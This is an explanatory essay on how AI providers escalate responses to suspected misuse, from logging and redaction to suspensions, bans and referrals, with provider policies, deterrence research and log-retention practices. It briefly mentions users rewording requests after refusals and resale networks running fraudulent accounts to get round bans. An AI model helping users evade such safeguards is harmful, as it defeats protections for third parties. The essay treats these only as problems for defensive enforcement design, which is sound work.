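# Graduated enforcement against AI misuse: from logging and throttling to suspensions and bans

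## What an enforcement ladder is and who needs one

An enforcement ladder is a set of responses to suspected misuse of a service, ordered from mild to severe, with rules for moving up and down. The responses, or rungs, range from recording what the user did, to slowing or suspending the account, to a permanent ban and a report to the police. Internet companies have used such ladders for years against spam, harassment and copyright infringement, and companies that offer AI systems now use them against people who seem to want help with fraud, hacking or weapons.

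Suppose a small software company runs a coding assistant with a million users. A user asks it for help breaking into a server, and the assistant declines. He rewords the request, and it declines again. On the third try he pastes in the server's address. Three messages are not enough to tell whether he is a criminal, an administrator who has lost the password to his own machine, a student working through a security exercise, or a tester whom the server's owner has hired to attack it.

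The company's lightest option is to log the exchange, which he will not notice. It can also act on the request itself. Redaction withholds all or part of an answer that could do harm, so he might get an explanation of how servers check passwords but no working attack. A fallback sends his request to a less capable model, which gives him weaker help. A delay holds the answer for a few seconds while a second check runs. Redaction, fallback and delay are request-level actions, which means they affect only one request or conversation. When he comes back to ask about a spreadsheet formula, the assistant treats him like anyone else.

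Account-level actions affect what a user can do from then on. Throttling limits how much or how fast they can use the assistant, which barely affects someone typing by hand but severely hampers someone running a script. A warning tells the user which rule the company thinks they broke. It may come with a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards a heavier response and may expire. A suspension blocks access temporarily, and a ban blocks it permanently. A referral passes the case to the police or another authority, after which the company no longer controls what happens to the user.

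The company's response starts with a flag, which is a signal that a request or account may break the rules. The flag can come from a classifier (a program that sorts requests by risk), a rule, a reviewer or a report. A flag is only a suspicion. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that an extra check on a request does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

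How much to trust a flag depends on the base rate, the share of users who are misusing the system, which is probably tiny on a coding assistant. A false positive is an innocent request or account that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misuse. When misuse is rare, even a good classifier can flag more innocent users than guilty ones, because there are so many more innocent users.

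### What a sanction is for

A sanction can stop a user from doing harm (which criminologists call incapacitation), discourage that user and others from future misuse (deterrence), or give the company time to learn more about the user. The rungs differ a good deal in which of these they achieve, so a company that has not decided what it wants from a sanction may well pick the wrong one.

| Rung | Stops this user? | Discourages? | Buys time? |
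|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | No | Only if users know about it | Yes, this is its main use |
| Redaction | For that request | A little | Some |
| Fallback | Partly, through weaker help | Hardly, if he does not notice | Some |
| Delay | Only if the check fails | Hardly | Yes, a few seconds |
| Throttling | Partly | Somewhat, as a nuisance | Yes |
| Warning | No | Yes, this is its main use | Some, if he explains himself |
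| Suspension | While it lasts | Yes | Yes |
| Ban | Until he finds another way in | Others, if they hear of it | No |
| Referral | Only if the authority acts | Possibly | No, the inquiry passes to others |

These entries follow from how each rung works. Research is needed to show whether penalties deter people in practice, but a warning is unlikely to deter a user who doesn't believe something worse will follow. If the man with the server is a determined attacker, a warning leaves him as capable as before.

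A ban stops an account, and only indirectly the person using it. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) notes in its guide for moderators that a platform can extend a ban to new accounts that the same user opens, but only if it can identify them.

Suspension is the most versatile rung. TSPA describes platforms that impose timed suspensions of growing length before a ban, partly to change the user's behaviour and partly to show that the violations are adding up. Other suspensions last until the user does something. Platforms use them when they suspect an account takeover, want the user to read and acknowledge the rules, or need answers for an investigation. This second kind seems the best fit for the user with the server, because an honest tester can show his authorisation and regain access the same day. It could also reveal that a thief had taken over the account, which a ban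 would not.

### Google's sequence and Goldman's remedies

Google publishes a short ladder for the Gemini API, the interface through which developers build its Gemini models into their own software. In Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company lists the steps it may take when a developer's use does not fit its policies:

1. It gets in touch by email, to understand the use case and look for ways to bring it into compliance.
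2. It limits use of the API temporarily.
3. It suspends access temporarily.
4. It closes the account permanently, as a last resort and for serious violations.

The sequence starts with a question to the developer, which serves mainly to gain time. The last step can extend beyond the product that the developer misused, since Google reserves the right to close access to its other services as well. For someone who also keeps email and files with Google, that could be a far larger loss than the API. Google does not give rules there for moving from one step to the next, such as how many violations lead from a limit to a suspension, and it does not state how long either lasts. Developers can appeal a suspension or closure through a link that Google includes when it contacts them about it.

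Google's enforcement steps vary by customer. Google may first ask businesses that use its models through Vertex AI, part of its cloud service, for clarification. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, suspension or termination may follow if the customer fails to address the behaviour, or if the abuse is recurring or severe. Severe abuse can therefore lead to suspension or termination without the earlier steps. Google notifies consumers once it has confirmed a violation. According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations may restrict their use of the AI product, their whole Google account, or both.

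Internet services have tried many more than four steps. In *Content Moderation Remedies* (2021), Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, lists about three dozen responses to rule-breaking, each used by at least one service. He argues against the habit of treating moderation as a choice between leaving something up and taking it down. One of his examples is a doctored video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that spread in May 2019. Twitter left it up, YouTube removed it, and Facebook kept it but warned users who went to share it that fact-checkers had more information.

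He sorts the remedies into five families, and they transfer to AI systems unevenly:

- **Content** (eight remedies). These act on a single item, and include removing it or redacting only the offending part. Redaction carries over directly to a model's answers.
- **Accounts** (six). Termination and suspension are here, and so is a lower level of service. The game *League of Legends*, for instance, puts some offenders in slower queues, which is close to throttling.
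- **Visibility** (eleven). These hide or demote what a user posts. They have little hold on a private conversation with a model, which has no audience to begin with.
- **Money** (four). A service can withhold earnings or impose a fine, which works where it pays its users or holds their funds. Most AI products do neither.
- **Other** (seven). This family holds strikes and warnings, user education and reports to the police. It also holds blocklists that several companies share, such as the one Uber and Lyft keep of drivers accused of assault.

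Of the factors that Goldman proposes for choosing between remedies, severity and confidence bear most directly on a ladder. He imagines severity as a scale from 0 to 100. Above some threshold, removal is automatic, as with images of child sexual abuse, and below it the response grows with the offence. Confidence matters because a service often suspects a violation that it cannot prove. In that case Goldman advises a milder remedy, which does less damage if the suspicion is wrong and lets further facts emerge. He compares it to a preliminary injunction, the provisional order that a court can make before it has decided a case. For the user with the server, the possible offence is serious and the evidence is thin, which favours a hold that the company can reverse.

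But extra rungs can make enforcement slower and less consistent. In Goldman's worked example, a reviewer handles one case a minute, and choosing from a menu of remedies adds ten seconds to each violation, which is over 15% more work. Each added choice also gives reviewers another chance to treat the same conduct differently, so a small company should probably keep its ladder short.

### Who polices whom

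The software company in the example buys access to the model behind its assistant from a provider, the company that runs the model. The software company is the deployer, the organisation that makes the system available to users. A provider can be its own deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but when the two are separate there are two enforcement ladders, one that the deployer applies to its users and one that the provider applies to the deployer.

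The provider needs its own ladder because the deployer may be the one misusing the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of controlling AI systems in use. It treats developer, deployer, end user and the person who modifies a model as separate roles, any of which an adversary can fill. For example, a user can try to trick the model, and a deployer can lie about which model it is running. Working commercial technology already exists for most of the controls, but Ansari finds that they are ready only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability.

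OpenAI's rules for companies that build on its models apply to both individual end users and whole organisations. OpenAI's *Safety checks* covers, for now, mainly risky biology and chemistry. When an end user looks suspicious, OpenAI may delay the answer while it runs further checks, and after a high-confidence violation it blocks that user from its models. When an organisation as a whole repeatedly crosses the risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI also expects the deployer to do part of the enforcement by keeping blocked users from opening new accounts, and warns that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

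The organisation gets a warning and some days to fix the problem. An individual user blocked by mistake cannot regain access under the same identifier, because OpenAI states that it cannot currently unblock one.

OpenAI's approach to hacking is somewhat gentler and close to the invented case. The company says in *Cybersecurity checks* that it may temporarily limit access while it reviews suspicious activity, and that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work. Deployers can send a safety identifier with each request, a pseudonymous code that lets OpenAI tell end users apart. OpenAI can then cut off a single user, after human review and warnings. Without the identifier, the whole organisation may lose access, so a few people trying to break into servers could leave everyone else without the coding assistant.

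### What a cut-off costs

A suspension can harm some users much more than others. A consumer can usually switch to a rival service the same day, but may lose data. Some holders of closed OpenAI accounts lost their saved chats and the assistant's memories of them, according to unverified user reports in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026). A pupil who uses the assistant through a school has less choice, because the school picked the product and homework is still due when the account is suspended.

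Cutting off a clinician's access also harms patients, who have broken no rule. Clinicians have legitimate reasons to ask about lethal doses, so the users whom a cut-off would harm most may also be among those a classifier flags most often. A hospital deployer would do well to rely on actions against individual requests and a quick route to a human reviewer.

A business can lose access for its whole workforce at once. In April 2026, the automated safeguards of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, mistakenly suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). Staff lost the tool, their integrations and their conversation histories. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation, claims CTO, and issues warning* quotes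 the firm's technology chief complaining that nobody there had any idea which policy they had breached. Anthropic later restored the accounts.

### Safety enforcement and commercial enforcement

Providers also cut people off for reasons that have little to do with harm. Safety enforcement aims to stop users from doing damage with the system. Commercial enforcement protects the provider's revenue, capacity and contracts from people who use the service from unsupported regions, resell access, or use it more heavily than its price allows for. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of 62 AI services and found that 50 restrict passing access on to others, 49 restrict bypassing usage limits and 48 restrict account sharing.

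Excess load caused disputes in early 2026, when subscribers began to connect their accounts to agents, programs that work through tasks on their own for hours. The Next Web (2026) reported that one agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing on a $200-a-month plan. Google suspended customers who had connected outside agents to its Antigravity coding tool, including some who paid up to $250 a month, and called the practice abuse. The developers said they had stayed within their quotas and that the terms did not explicitly forbid the practice, according to Techzine's *Google intervenes in heavy use of Antigravity and Gemini*. Google later announced an automated reversal for all affected accounts in the forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING*.

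A deployer can also lose access to a model for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic gave the coding tool Windsurf less than a week's notice before withdrawing nearly all of its direct capacity, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. Commercial restrictions can also trigger abuse enforcement. The same article reports that when Anthropic blocked outside tools from posing as its own coding program in January 2026, its abuse filters automatically banned some of the users, and the company had to reverse those bans.

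Some cases belong to both kinds. Anthropic gives national security as its reason for not selling Claude in China, so a ban for using it from there is more than a commercial matter. Resale is also ambiguous, because a provider that sees only the reseller's account cannot tell which of the reseller's customers are dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one resale network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

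Published ban counts combine different kinds of violations. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025 and mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, which sets rules for what people may do with Claude. For the second half of the year, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million and cited its consumer and commercial terms and its Supported Region Policy as well as the Usage Policy. It used the same broader description for the first half of 2026, when the total rose to 11.4 million, nearly eight times the previous figure. The company does not say whether it changed what it counts or only how it describes the count, and it does not break the total down by rule. The 11.4 million accounts could include many people who wanted help with something dangerous, or could be mostly fake accounts created by a few resale networks.

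## What research on deterrence says about escalating penalties

The number of accounts a provider closes does not show whether the closures deter anyone. Researchers have studied deterrence mostly outside AI, among criminals, polluters and people who share pirated music, though experiments on online platforms are closer to the AI case. The results apply unevenly to AI because providers often don't know who is behind an account, whereas courts usually know whom they are punishing.

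### Becker's model

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). In this model, a person breaks the law if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time on something else. In its simplest form, an offence is worth committing when the gain is larger than *p* × *f*, where *p* is the chance of being caught and punished and *f* is the penalty.

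Suppose a man can make $500 by having an AI model write phishing emails. The provider has a 2% chance of catching him, and losing his account would cost him $200. His expected penalty is 2% of $200, or $4, so he goes ahead. Doubling either the penalty or the chance of catching him would raise the expected penalty to $8. At a 2% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $25,000 to outweigh the $500.

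A provider cannot impose a penalty that large. On its own authority it can do little worse than close his account, and if he can buy another for $20, a ban costs him about $20. Even if the provider caught him every time, a ban would not deter him if it came after he had his emails. Refusing the request would deter him, because he would no longer gain the $500.

Becker's full model uses utility instead of money, so a person's attitude to risk affects what deters them. A person who enjoys risk responds more to a 10% rise in the chance of conviction than to a 10% rise in the penalty, while a cautious person responds more to the rise in the penalty. Becker concluded that if offenders fear detection more than sentences, as judges had long observed, they must on balance like risk.

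The model also contains an argument for rare, severe penalties. Becker adds up the damage from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them, and looks for the combination of enforcement and punishment that makes the total smallest. Catching people is expensive, and if offenders are indifferent to risk, the state can halve the chance of conviction, double the penalty and get the same deterrence with fewer police. An AI provider with few reviewers but the power to ban users might find this attractive. But Becker's total leaves out the harm to people punished by mistake, and a severe penalty does the most harm when it falls on one of them.

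### Certainty and severity

In practice, the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty do not seem interchangeable. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews the evidence in *Deterrence* and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters much better than the severity of the punishment. He distinguishes being caught by the police from the later steps of being charged, convicted and sentenced, because nearly all the evidence concerns being caught.

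Nagin relies on five studies to assess the effect of severity. Prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, took felons caught with guns to federal court, where sentences were far longer, with no apparent effect on gun homicides. Two studies looked at young people reaching the age when adult courts take over and penalties rise sharply. In Florida, offending barely changed at 18. In a national survey, young men who had reached the age for adult court put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

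California's "three strikes" law lowered arrest rates by about 20% among people with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, compared with similar people with one strike. The extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have. The last of the five was a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, in which the imminent threat of even a short jail term got many of them to pay.

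Nagin infers that a penalty has to hurt to deter people, but that lengthening an already long one adds little deterrence. If the same holds for account penalties, introducing a short suspension where there was no penalty would deter more misuse than replacing a long suspension with a ban.

The evidence on certainty comes mostly from changes in policing. In September 1944 the German occupiers arrested Denmark's whole police force, and street robbery rose sharply. In Washington, D.C., terror alerts raised the police presence around the National Mall by perhaps 50%, and crime there fell. Researchers in Minneapolis picked high-crime spots at random and had the police roughly double their patrols, after which calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks most of this effect comes from officers whose presence prevents the offence, whom he calls sentinels, and much less from arrests afterwards.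 A refusal or a visible check on a request acts like a sentinel, while a ban three weeks later is closer to an arrest.

These findings may not apply fully to AI misuse, for two reasons. When the Danish police disappeared, fraud rose much less than robbery, presumably because fraudsters had never worried much about patrols, and a lot of AI misuse is more like fraud than robbery. Being caught also deters people partly because it damages their standing with family, friends and employers, which isn't a risk for someone using a throwaway email address.

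Punishing people does not reliably change their behavior. Petrich, Pratt and colleagues (2021) combined 116 studies in *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* and found that custody, compared with penalties such as probation, either makes no difference to reoffending or slightly increases it. Suspending an account is very different from imprisonment, but a provider should still measure what suspended users do next before assuming the suspension worked.

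### The Hawaii experiment and its replication

If certainty matters more than severity, short penalties imposed every time should deter better than long ones imposed rarely. Judge Steven Alm tried this in Hawaii in 2004 with people on probation. Under ordinary probation, officers often let violations pile up until one led to a long prison term. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, describe this as a trap. As violations increase, officers and courts can process a smaller share of them, so each violation is less likely to be punished.

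Alm's programme, known as HOPE, began with a warning from the judge in open court. Probationers then faced random drug tests about six times a month, instead of one scheduled test. Every detected violation led to a hearing, usually within 72 hours, and typically a few days in jail. Judges at first set jail terms of different lengths and found that longer terms worked no better.

In a trial that began in October 2007, a computer assigned 330 of 493 probationers to HOPE and left 163 on ordinary probation. Pew Center on the States' *The Impact of Hawaii's HOPE Program on Drug Use, Crime and Recidivism* (2010) reports that after a year, 21% of the HOPE group had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47% of the others, and 13% of their drug tests were positive, compared with 46%. Courts revoked probation for 7% of the HOPE group and 15% of the others. Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE* reports that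 the HOPE group received an average of 138 days of prison and jail time, compared with 267 for the others.

These results were striking, and other courts quickly copied the programme. Nagin (2016), in *Project HOPE*, cites a count of at least 160 imitations in the United States. The Justice Department then funded a much larger test, with 1,504 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018) ran the test and reported it in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*. They again assigned people at random, and they found that the four sites largely followed the model.

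The large effects did not reappear. Police rearrested 40% of the HOPE group and 44% of those on ordinary probation. The rates of probation revocation were 25% and 22%, and the rates of conviction for new offences were 28% and 26%. HOPE also cost more because it sent more people to jail and residential treatment.

HOPE probation did change some behaviour. In the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018), 30% of HOPE probationers missed a visit to their officer, compared with 44% of other probationers, and fewer tested positive for drugs at follow-up interviews. The threat of penalties seems to have reduced the conduct that officers watched most closely, but not crime in general.

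A separate trial with 400 high-risk probationers in Delaware also found little difference. Cook had been persuaded by the Hawaii results, but in *Behavioral Science Critique of HOPE* (2016) he wrote with regret that HOPE might do no better on average than ordinary probation.

Lattimore and colleagues suggest that HOPE did much better in Hawaii because the ordinary probation it was compared with there left more room for improvement. In two of their four sites, courts revoked probation for only 9% and 13% of people on ordinary probation, and at least one site already used short jail stays. Alm also told them that he had designed the sanctions to support a strong rehabilitation programme, while the version the Justice Department asked the sites to run put the sanctions first.

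Defenders of HOPE argue that the program was carried out badly. Marron Institute's *Experimental Findings on HOPE Probation* argues that the sites jailed people for more than ten days per violation on average, while Hawaii had cut this to two days for most violations. It also argues that the sites enforced far too many rules, with some jailing people for unpaid probation fees, and that the evaluators counted results from the first day, before probationers had any reason to believe the threats. More broadly, the institute argues that a failure of HOPE in four counties does not refute the general idea of swift, certain and fair sanctions. *HOPE Probation*, a reply to the evaluators, agrees that they confused HOPE with this general idea, but defends HOPE as a distinct strategy.

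Some of these objections are reasonable, especially the one about too many rules, but later evidence makes it harder to believe that better execution would reproduce the Hawaii results. *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* (Pattavina, Long and colleagues, 2024) pooled 24 evaluations and found a real but very small reduction in reoffending. Differences in how the programmes worked explained little of the variation in results. The gap narrowed even in Hawaii, where Lattimore and colleagues report that 42% of the HOPE group and 47% of the comparison group faced a new charge in a longer follow-up. That difference could be due to chance, although revocations stayed lower in the HOPE group.

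An AI company can check every request and act faster than any probation office, but it is much worse at determining whether someone broke the rules. A HOPE probationer who denied using drugs could have a second test to confirm the result, whereas a classifier's flag often has no equivalent check. Swiftly penalizing every flag would therefore punish innocent users too.

### Reasons for starting low

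The case for mild first steps does not depend on HOPE. It rests on several older arguments, each with its own mechanism.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) that penalties have to rise with the severity of the offence, because otherwise they don't discourage people from choosing a worse one. A thief who would lose his hand for stealing five dollars may as well take five thousand. Economists call this principle marginal deterrence. If a provider bans people for a single crude attempt to get round a refusal, a user who has already made one has no reason to hold back from something dangerous. Stigler's argument is about how bad an offence is, but many penalty ladders count only how often a user offends. A ladder that gives one strike for a rude image and one for malware gives users no extra reason to avoid the worse offence, however many steps it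 has.

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes how regulators can get businesses to comply by using a pyramid of responses. Persuasion is at the wide base, followed by warnings, fines, criminal penalties and, at the tip, loss of a licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a firm resists and comes back down when it cooperates. Most firms comply when asked, so most cases need little enforcement, and punishing those firms first would alienate the ones that meant well. The heavier penalties also make persuasion more effective, provided that firms believe the regulator will use them. Google's enforcement sequence for its Gemini API follows a similar pattern, starting with an email to the developer.

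The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found graduated penalties in communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests or irrigation channels for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she argued that these penalties help because people keep to a limit as long as they trust others to do the same. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and shows everyone else that someone is checking. A heavy fine for a farmer who took extra water in a bad week would cause resentment. This mechanism is weaker for AI because users rarely see what happens to one another, but it may work within a school or company where they do.

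American factories mostly obeyed pollution rules even though inspectors seldom came and fines were small. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington showed how this could happen if the regulator keeps two lists. It rarely inspects firms on the ordinary list. When it catches one breaking the rules, it moves the firm to a watch list, with frequent inspections and heavier fines, and the firm has to pass an inspection to get off.

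In an invented example, a user gains 10 points in each month that he misuses a system. On the ordinary list, he has a one-in-ten chance each month of being caught, which only moves him to the watch list. There is then an even chance each month that the provider checks him, and he loses 16 points if it finds a violation. His expected penalty on the watch list is 8 points a month, less than the gain, so by Becker's comparison he should continue the misuse and net 2 points a month. But if he behaves, he leaves the watch list after two months on average and can then misuse the system for another ten before the provider catches him again. He gains 100 points over those twelve months, or more than 8 a month, so he behaves while on the watch list.

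He also misbehaves for the other ten months. Watching past offenders closely helps a small team make weak penalties more effective, but the team still has to find new offenders.

Stigler's argument applies even to a single encounter, but Harrington's depends on repeated dealings with a user whom the provider can recognise. The pyramid and Ostrom's fines mostly depend on this too. A user who returns under another name after each warning never faces more than the lowest penalty. Where one answered request could do enormous harm, a provider cannot wait to see whether a warning works.

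### Copyright notices as a precedent

The closest thing to an online trial of escalating penalties came from the music and film industries. Under "graduated response", an internet provider forwards notices to subscribers whose connections someone has apparently used to share pirated files, and penalties follow if the sharing continues. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, lists slower connections among the intermediate penalties, so these schemes are a precedent for throttling as well as warnings.

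France began sending notices in September 2010, under a law known as HADOPI after the agency that ran it. A subscriber first got an email. A second allegation within six months brought another email and a registered letter. A third within a year led to an investigation and possibly a prosecution, after which a judge could fine the subscriber up to €1,500 and suspend the connection for up to a year. The original law had let the agency cut people off, but France's Constitutional Council ruled that only a judge could do that.

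Very few cases reached the most severe penalties. *Evaluating Graduated Response* (Giblin, 2014) counts about 2 million first notices and 201,000 second notices by July 2013, then 710 investigations. By September four cases had gone to trial. One court ordered a fifteen-day restriction of access, but the government abolished that penalty before the restriction took effect. The culture minister had originally suggested there would be 1,000 disconnections a day. In one of the four cases the court fined a man €150 although his then-wife had admitted downloading the songs. The court could fine him because prosecutors charged account holders with failing to secure their connections and never tried to prove who had shared the files. AI providers have a similar problem identifying who misused a shared account.

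Only one first notice in ten led to a second, but that doesn't show that the other recipients stopped. Copyright owners had sent more than 18 million allegations by July 2011 and the agency acted on a small fraction of them, so many people who carried on would never have received a second notice. Others changed their method. The Lescure Report, a 2013 review for the French government, concluded that file sharing had perhaps fallen but that the traffic had moved to other illegal sources rather than legal ones. France Telecom reportedly saw more streaming and more encrypted traffic soon after the law took effect, according to a passage of Giblin's article reproduced by Monica H (2015) in *Giblin(2014) Evaluating Graduated Response*. In July 2013 the government abolished suspension as a penalty for failing to secure a connection.

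The most favourable evidence comes from Brett Danaher and colleagues (2014), who compared iTunes sales in France with those in other European countries. They estimated that the law raised song sales by 22.5% and album sales by 25%. The rise began before the first notices went out, so it may have come from publicity about the law alone, or from something else happening in France.

Michael Arnold and colleagues (2014) surveyed French internet users and found that the Hadopi anti-piracy law had no substantial deterrent effect. Users who knew more about the law and about other ways to pirate had moved to unmonitored channels. Their model also implies that under any system that starts with a warning, raising the chance of detection does not deter people from offending once.

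Giblin judged the schemes in several countries by whether they reduced infringement, enlarged the legal market or encouraged new work, and found little evidence that they did any of these. She also criticized the standard of proof, since the recording industry had cited falling use of file-sharing networks as a success without accounting for where the users went.

The American version, the Copyright Alert System, ran from 2013 to 2017 as a private agreement between copyright owners and five large internet providers. A subscriber could receive up to six alerts. The early ones explained the rules, the middle ones required an acknowledgement, and the last ones could lead to a temporarily slower connection. The system did not require providers to close anyone's account. The organisation running it reported about 1.3 million alerts in its first ten months, fewer than 3% of them at the final stage,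 but without a comparison group these figures are little evidence of whether people stopped infringing. When the system closed, the film industry's association said it had not been able to deal with hard-core repeat infringers.

### Which misusers a threat can move

The table below is an inference from this research. Nobody has tested it on AI users, and the categories overlap.

| Misuser | Can a threat move them? | Why | More promising response |
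|---|---|---|---|
| Careless: does not know the rule | Easily | Has little to gain and mainly needs telling | A clear notice |
| Curious: wants to see what the system will do | Usually | A small gain, so a mild but likely penalty outweighs it | Refusal, then a prompt warning |
| Opportunist: misuses it when that looks easy | Partly | Weighs gain against risk, much as Becker assumed | Visible checks and short suspensions |
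| Professional criminal | Hardly, by account penalties | A replacement account is a business expense | Blocking the help itself; tracing; referral |
| State team | Hardly at all | The employer bears the cost and may shield its staff | Blocking; passing evidence to authorities |
| Person in crisis | No, and a threat may do harm | Is unlikely to be weighing later penalties | Support and a route to human help |

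A provider seldom knows at the start which users will stop after a warning and which will persist. Hawken and Kleiman describe a method they call behavioural triage, which means applying a small penalty to everyone who breaks the rules and seeing who continues. In the Hawaii pilot, about half the probationers never missed or failed a drug test in their first year. Roughly a third of the rest stopped after one violation, and a third of those remaining stopped after two. The court reserved compulsory treatment for the 15% or so who went on violating. A provider could similarly reserve its human investigators for users who persist after a warning.

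The French experience shows where this could go wrong. An account that goes quiet after a warning may belong to a curious student who has stopped, or to a criminal who has opened another account. Triage also gives everyone at least one more try, which is too many when someone asks for help with a biological weapon. Triage is equally wrong for people who may be about to hurt themselves, who should be offered help the first time instead of being given a strike.

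## Logging activity and tracing it to a user

A provider can treat a persistent user differently from a careless one only if it knows which users it has already warned. If a man asks a coding assistant three times for help breaking into a server and the company keeps no record, each attempt looks like his first.

The heavier responses all depend on such a record, because both the company that bans someone and whoever hears the appeal have to know what that person did. Belo complained that nobody there knew which policy they had breached. A provider can answer a complaint like that only if it has stored the requests that led to the sanction.

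A company also has to trace the logged activity to a user. If it logs 400 dangerous requests without knowing how many people sent them, it can see that it has a problem but not whom to warn.

### What to store and for how long

The fullest record is the text of the exchange. It lets a reviewer see that a user pasted in an address after two refusals, or that a flagged message was dialogue from a novel. Text is also by far the most sensitive thing to keep. A flag that records only the date and the rule in question is enough for counting strikes, but nobody can check later whether it was right. A classifier's score adds a measure of confidence, but it means little once the provider has replaced that classifier. A short summary preserves some context, but nobody can correct a mistake in it after the original text is gone.

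OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, and these can hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Google keeps prompts, context and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but when its classifiers flag a chat, it can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same two periods for consumers' flagged chats. The company has stricter terms for its most capable models, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists.

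| Service | What the provider keeps | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses, classifier outputs | Up to 30 days by default |
| Google Gemini API | Prompts, context, outputs | 55 days |
| Anthropic API | Inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic Covered Models | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days by default |
| Anthropic consumer chats | Chats that the user has deleted | Up to 30 more days |
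| Anthropic, flagged chats | Text | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, flagged chats | Classifier scores | Up to 7 years |

The retention period limits which later enforcement steps are fair. If strikes last a year but the text is deleted after 30 days, nobody can check the evidence when a user appeals in the third month. Under Anthropic's periods, a score could be kept five years longer than the text behind it. An old score might justify a closer look at someone, but would be poor grounds for a ban. A simple safeguard is to make each strike expire no later than the evidence for it.

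### Who may read the logs

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models and others through its Azure cloud, may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review when its software detects signs of abuse. AI models review the sample first, without storing it, and people review it where necessary. Human reviewers can open only exchanges that the system has flagged or that belong to a suspicious pattern. They look up individual requests from a secured computer, after a manager has approved the access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

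Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes similar limits. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, and only a small group of approved reviewers can gain access, for example after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access. Such a log is worth keeping even in a small company, because reviewers could easily use their access to snoop on customers.

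A provider that has agreed to store none of a customer's content may later want to make an exception. OpenAI can impose what it calls Safety Retention on a particular customer for particular models if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. It gives written notice in advance, and may then store the content its classifiers flag and let people read it. Microsoft may ask a customer with signs of severe or recurring abuse to accept human review, which lowers the risk of throttling or suspension later.

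Closer logging is milder than a suspension and can clear an innocent customer. For a single user, it could reasonably start after repeated flags, or after one flag for something very dangerous, and end on a date the AI company sets at the start. Advance notice is harder to justify as a rule for every case. It works well when an honest business customer has one bad employee, but it gives a business that exists to misuse the model time to move elsewhere.

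### Log minimisation and other uses

Log minimisation means stripping personal data from stored records. To count a user's attempts to break into servers, the company needs the offending requests and a code for the user, but not his name or the illness he mentioned earlier in the same conversation. The server address he pasted in may also identify somebody, but stripping it would leave a reviewer unable to establish whether he had permission to test that machine.

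Other departments will find uses for any logs that are kept. The product team may want difficult conversations for training, and a list of people who asked about debt or addiction would interest advertisers and insurers. Google says it uses data logged for abuse monitoring only to enforce its policies, and not to train or fine-tune models.

Such a limit makes sense because users who accept monitoring for safety have not agreed to other uses of their data. Each new use also gives someone in the company a reason to keep the data longer and show it to more people. An enforcement team will check a flag before acting on it, but an employer or insurer who receives the flag may treat it as proof of misuse.

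### How a safety identifier works

To a provider, a deployer's million users may look like one customer. OpenAI's safety identifier separates them like this:

1. The deployer takes something stable about the user, such as an email address or internal user ID, and hashes it. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and there is no practical way to run the function backwards.
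2. The deployer attaches the string to every request from that user. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session ID instead.
3. OpenAI can now connect requests from the same user, and delay or block that user alone. Once it has blocked an identifier, every later request with that string returns an error.
4. The deployer can look up which of its accounts the string belongs to and deal with the user directly.

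A hashed email address can still be identified, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. The deployer can prevent this by including a secret key in the hash. But two deployers with different keys will then produce different strings for the same person, so someone OpenAI has blocked in one product can start again with a new identifier in another.

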